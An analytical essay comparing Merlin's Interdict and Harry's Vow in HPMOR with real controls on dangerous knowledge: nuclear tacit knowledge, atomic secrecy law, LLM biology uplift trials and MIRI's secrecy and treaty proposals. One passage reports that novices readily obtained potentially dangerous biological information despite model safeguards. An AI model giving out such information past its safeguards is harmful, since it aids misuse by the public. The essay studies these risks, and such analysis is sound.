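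This custom restricts a modest piece of knowledge roughly as the Interdict restricts powerful spells. Its weakness is that anyone can look for the pattern in the printed recipes, and finding it shows only that the finder is clever. Harry's first idea for the battle is a small sacrificial ritual, which he gives up after his friend Neville screams at him a great deal, and his second is to invent a new potion. He goes to Professor Flitwick, who teaches Charms, only because he can't work out how to stir it.

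Flitwick and Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, make Harry explain his theory and forbid him to tell Neville or Hermione, and Flitwick mimes snapping a wand in half. They also suggest that he look in the library for an existing recipe with the effect he wants. This is sensible, since Harry has less reason to try something dangerous if he has a safe way to win his battle.

In the battle, Harry's potion releases the sunlight that went into growing a heap of acorns. The purple glare blinds anyone without green glasses. Some of Draco's soldiers have green goggles too, because a scout had seen Harry's troops wearing them and Draco ordered copies without knowing what they were for. Like Flyorov, Draco learned something useful about a secret from how the people who knew it behaved.

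Dumbledore and McGonagall also told Harry to keep quiet about a discovery that was entirely his own. Wizards believed that Transfiguration, which turns one thing into another, worked only on whole objects until Harry, reasoning from physics, learned to change part of one. In chapter 114 he uses this to kill the thirty-six followers of Voldemort who surround him and to disable Voldemort, who had let him keep his wand. A reader in the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, March 2015* (2015) credited Dumbledore with this victory, because Dumbledore had McGonagall intercept Harry's discoveries and swore Harry to silence, which left Voldemort unprepared. This gives Dumbledore too much credit, since he could not have foreseen the fight, but Voldemort would surely have taken the wand if he had known what Harry could do.

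### The Unbreakable Vow

In chapter 113, shortly before the fight, Voldemort makes Harry take an Unbreakable Vow, a promise that magic prevents him from breaking. Voldemort has heard a prophecy that Harry will end the world. Harry swears not to destroy the world by any act of his own and to take no chances about it. If circumstances force him to choose, he may accept a lesser destruction to avoid a greater one. He may also depart from the Vow if the Vow itself seems to him to be leading to the world's destruction, but only if a friend he has confided in honestly agrees. The Vow imposes on Harry, the person Voldemort fears most, the discipline that Voldemort complained in chapter 20 that Muggles lacked.

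The Vow has its first great effect the next day, in *Chapter 119*. Harry now owns the Philosopher's Stone, which can restore one person to health and youth every 234 seconds, or about 134,000 people a year. He expects this to be enough to stop all wizards, goblins and house-elves from dying. He explains this to McGonagall and two other allies, asks one of them to announce that the healing will be available to all, and plans a fortified hospital at Hogwarts with guards bound by Vows of their own. Harry thinks Nicholas Flamel, who had kept the Stone to himself, had more blood on his hands than a hundred Voldemorts.

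Harry then tries to announce the next steps, preparing to end the Statute of Secrecy, the law that hides wizards from Muggles, and offering magical healing to the whole world, but the Vow keeps his lips from moving. If six billion Muggles were thinking about how to use magic, somebody would think of Transfiguring antimatter, plague or a speck of loose up quarks (particles normally locked inside protons and neutrons), and somebody would try it. Harry would like to talk himself out of this conclusion, but the Vow prevents that too.

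His fear depends mostly on the number of people. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in a billion would think of such an experiment and carry it out. The chance that anyone does so is about 0.001% among ten thousand people and 99.8% among six billion. Muggles would need a wizard's help, which lowers the rate, but even at one in ten billion, the chance among six billion people would be about 45%.

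The Interdict does not protect against this. Hogwarts teaches Transfiguration to eleven-year-olds, and any Muggle library has a book that names the quarks. Harry recognises that a single Muggleborn who knew those names might be enough to cause the disaster. Hogwarts admits Muggleborns every year, so keeping the Statute makes the disaster less likely but does not rule it out.

The harm is enormous. About fifty million people died each year in the early 1990s, more than 370 times as many as the Stone could heal. A dying Muggle could accuse Harry of the same thing he has just accused Flamel of. Harry could answer that Flamel risked much less by sharing the Stone's healing than he would by explaining magic to six billion people. This is a good reason not to explain magic, but a weaker reason not to heal Muggles, since wizards might treat a great many of them in secret. Harry drops the whole proposal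 without considering that possibility.

Harry has other secrets that are harder to defend. He asks Amelia Bones, the head of magical law enforcement, not to look too closely into how Voldemort's followers died. When she mentions that one of them may have left a ghost, he tells her to exorcise it before anyone talks to it. This keeps partial Transfiguration secret, but it also hides that Harry killed them all, and no one outside the room can find out which reason mattered more to him.

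### Harry inherits Merlin's problem

In the same chapter, Harry learns that Dumbledore has left him the Line of Merlin Unbroken, the short rod of dark stone that comes with the office of Chief Warlock. He hands the political duties to Bones and keeps the final responsibility. The Line is a key to the places where Merlin and his successors sealed things they wanted to keep out of circulation but did not want to destroy.

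The Line of Merlin Unbroken does not let its holder bypass the Interdict, even if the fate of the galaxy is at stake and the person asking seems sane and has taken an Unbreakable Vow. Merlin wanted the world to last for eons, and a single loophole would eventually lead to its destruction. The Line can reject obviously unworthy holders, but one day it will pass to somebody whose flaws are too subtle for it to detect. If a loophole carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe each year, the world would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand.

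Harry partly accepts this reasoning. Before he seals anything where later holders can retrieve it, he intends to ask whether its benefits over the next few thousand years will outweigh the disaster when someone eventually misuses it. He therefore takes on Merlin's work as a custodian, but he is willing to weigh harms against benefits, whereas Merlin allowed no exceptions. He also sighs sadly and thinks "Merlin, you idiot", without explaining why.

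Dumbledore's last letter to Harry contains a strong argument for exceptions. When Dumbledore was losing the first war against Voldemort, he went to the archive of prophecies and used a password that no holder of the Line had ever spoken, which he calls "a thing forbidden and yet not utterly forbidden". He listened to every prophecy on record, learned that the world was doomed, and found that only the prophecies about Harry left any room for its people to survive. He spent the rest of his life arranging the strange conditions those prophecies required. If Merlin had closed the archive as firmly as he closed the spellbooks, Dumbledore would have known none of this. Dumbledore also arranged for the prophecies to vanish when he was gone, because they had warned that Harry must not look at them.

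## How the Interdict compares with real controls on knowledge

The Interdict has four properties that no government has achieved in protecting its own secrets. It covers every spell above its threshold, including those invented after Merlin's death. It binds everyone, so neither Voldemort nor Harry can understand a dead wizard's notes on such spells. Nobody, including the holder of the Line of Merlin, can repeal it or grant an exception. Finally, it makes the notes meaningless without anyone looking at them, whereas an official who decides which pages to black out has to read them first and so learns the secrets.

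The Interdict can have these properties because it is magic, though whether it has the first is doubtful, since it does not cover Transfiguration. Real controls lack at least one of these properties, and usually several.

### Bomb-building as a craft

The closest real parallel to the Interdict is a barrier that nobody designed. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and from each other and that written instructions do not fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write down how they do it. The physics of the bomb will remain in libraries, but the skill of making one exists only in people. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the last designers would die without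 passing on their skill, and anyone who wanted a bomb afterwards would have to repeat much of the original invention.

The study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first bombs. In 1942 the physicist John Manley planned it for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected.

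MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer with a good background in physics had to work beside older designers for five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the trade fully. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that there were at most a few dozen fully experienced American designers and that the number was falling.

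Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that designers could acquire judgement only by testing helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have liked to say that their programs were enough.

The history of the bomb's spread is better evidence because it doesn't rely on what designers say about themselves. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. American officials believed that China gave Pakistan a complete design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it,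 and one official remarked that having the instructions doesn't mean you can succeed at the first attempt.

These delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge, because all three countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, a vast industrial job however well they understood the design. Livermore, a second American laboratory, did not have that problem, and its staff could read the Los Alamos files. Yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that had held the bomb still standing. Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried design, however, so its failures do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge either.

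The main objection is that determined groups do rebuild the skill. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first test of every foreign programme succeeded. They conceded that later builders know the job is possible, that people can learn much of the craft in civilian nuclear power, and that somebody content with a crude device might avoid most of the difficulties. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how Livermore recruited three young physicists in the 1960s who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons work inside, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the weapon, which is the stage that requires most of the craft.

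Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge will probably still get its bomb, but will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. This seems right, and the delay gives other governments time to respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of such skill as only one part of permanent disarmament, alongside dismantling a weapons programme's materials and institutions.

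Tacit knowledge resembles the Interdict in that it binds everyone and needs no censor. Stalin could not give his physicists the skills to build a bomb by ordering them to build one. Unlike the Interdict, however, tacit knowledge does not single out what is dangerous, since the need for it makes violins hard to copy as well as warheads. The barrier is also not permanent. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first required a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Manufacturers of such machines remove part of the barrier without anyone having decided to remove it. Equipment is not always enough, though, and Iraq, which bought much of what it wanted for its nuclear programme, still had no bomb in 1991 after some fifteen years, partly because it lacked skilled people.

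### Secrecy by law

The United States used the law to protect its nuclear secrets, rather than relying on how hard the weapons are to build. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anybody produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources, unless the government releases it. People who pass it on can go to prison, for life if they intend to harm the country. The 1946 act also ended nuclear cooperation with the British, who had helped build the bomb.

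In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print an article by Howard Morland with his conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government went to court to stop it and eventually lost. By then, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the case had drawn wide attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also searched the open shelves of the Los Alamos library and found a report with detailed information about hydrogen bombs. It was there because somebody had declassified it by mistake.

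Everything that went wrong there came from the need for a censor. Officials must know a secret to recognise it in someone's article, they can misfile a document, and they reveal something whenever they object. The act also doesn't bind a physicist in Moscow. But people who run a system of secrecy can change their minds and judge what to release, which the Interdict can't do. In 1945 the American government published a general history of the bomb project so that citizens could debate atomic energy sensibly, but left out the plutonium bomb's design.

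### When software can teach

The Interdict stops a horcrux from teaching, but nothing in the real world stops a lifeless device from doing so. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind AI chatbots, can answer a beginner's questions at each step, analyze a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to try next. If novices mainly lack a patient teacher, LLMs might fill that role.

Biologists worry about this because some laboratory skills could help a person make a dangerous virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially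 dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless virus. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the best LLMs of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

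Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit that doubled the odds of success. People with LLMs did get further through most of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

People traditionally learn to grow human cells in a dish from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. Yet 55% of the internet group, which had no LLM, succeeded without a human teacher, compared with 69% of the LLM group. The internet group's result matters just as much for the comparison with Merlin's rule. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show how a skilled person's hands move without a living teacher present, and for this skill that was often enough.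 MacKenzie and Spinardi's contrast between written instructions and personal teaching leaves out recorded demonstrations.

Some of the failures also came from bad plans rather than a lack of manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the LLMs. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Hong's team had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could work, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Comparing the 12 successes with all 56 people had made manual skill look like the obstacle. The LLMs had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no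 longer make several of the same mistakes.

So part of the barrier was the poor software of mid-2025, and that part is disappearing. The rest is harder to measure, because seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, and those who planned badly might have failed at the lab work too. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but need years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. Some of their evidence is weak, because they point to the many thousands of students who learn laboratory work each year, most of whom have teachers. The cell-growing result does support their argument.

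GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the danger. Automation may also make the question less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn a plain-language request into an experiment on DNA and run the instruments. The laboratory still depends on the skill of the people who built, stocked and repaired it, but the person making the request does not need any.

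### MIRI's secret research and its public proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and works for, studies the dangers of AI much more capable than people. It has tried two ways of controlling knowledge. One was to withhold most of its own research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results inside the institute unless they specifically decided to release one, usually because they expected it to improve safety.

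Soares gave several reasons, and only some were about danger. He worried that work meant to make AI safer might also help others make it more powerful. He said that his researchers thought more freely when they could share ideas with colleagues without first considering that risk, and leave judging it until before publication. He also thought that outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and that explaining them would slow the work down.

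The policy prevented other researchers from finding mistakes in the work and donors from judging its quality. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark of OpenAI, who thought the step useful "if only" because others would learn its consequences. They learned less than he might have hoped, since most of the results stayed private. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure or kept anything dangerous from spreading.

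The policy bound only MIRI's staff, and anyone else could discover and publish the same ideas. In that respect it resembles the potion-makers' custom in HPMOR more than the Interdict.

The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* shifted the institute from technical research towards policy and public persuasion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then set out MIRI's plan for a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, but people could still use today's safe applications. A limit on scale alone would weaken as researchers learned to get the same ability from less computing power, so there is a case for restricting the research too.

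This plan is the closest MIRI has come to Merlin's ambition, and it runs into the same four difficulties. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, admits that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless research from dangerous research. Inspectors who could do so would also be among the people who best understood how to build the forbidden system. The agreement would not bind countries that refused to join. This gap looks fatal because MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts catastrophe if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI answers that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories that make them and the large data centres could deter or detect outsiders. Nuclear control similarly relies on restricting materials, since enriched uranium is easier to guard than the idea of a bomb.

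Any member could also leave the treaty, or all of them could abandon it. But Scher and colleagues intend the treaty, unlike the Interdict, to last only until AI development could go ahead without the dangers they describe.

### Openness or delay

Openness lets strangers find mistakes, even on sensitive subjects. The corrected count in the biology trial is a good example. Until Rodriguez and colleagues read the notebooks, a reader could reasonably have concluded that a lack of practical skill was protecting everybody. They needed access to the records, but nobody had to publish every conversation online. A small group of outside checkers can provide much of the benefit of openness if its members are independent enough to say unwelcome things.

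People also need to know about a danger in order to defend against it. Cryptographers publish their ciphers so that strangers will try to break them, because a flaw that only an enemy knows is worse than one that everybody knows. This argument depends on how quickly defenders can act. A company may repair faulty software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and no comparable fix exists for a hydrogen bomb.

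A third reason for openness is that the wrong people may keep the secret, as Voldemort did after he killed Slytherin's basilisk. This objection applies to secrecy laws, since they reserve the knowledge for one government. It applies less to MIRI's treaty, which would forbid the coalition's own members to build what it forbids to others. But they would still control the chips and the inspectors, and outsiders would have to trust them not to use either for an advantage.

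The case for delay starts from the fact that a withheld discovery can still be published later, whereas publication can't be undone. Suppose that withholding a discovery forfeits benefits worth *b* each year, that a disaster would do harm *H*, and that waiting *T* years lowers the chance of the disaster from *p* to *q*. The delay is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *b* × *T*. When *H* is enormous, even a small reduction in the chance justifies a long wait.

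If nobody uses the time, though, *q* equals *p* and the delay does only harm. Between the first American nuclear test in 1945 and the first Soviet one in 1949, governments discussed international control of atomic energy but did not agree on it. GovAI advises AI companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which is a way to make *q* smaller than *p*. The formula also counts against a rule with no end date, because *b* × *T* keeps growing while the disaster can be averted only once. MIRI's proposal avoids that problem in principle by ending when the danger does, but it needs someone who can recognise that moment and convince rival governments of it.
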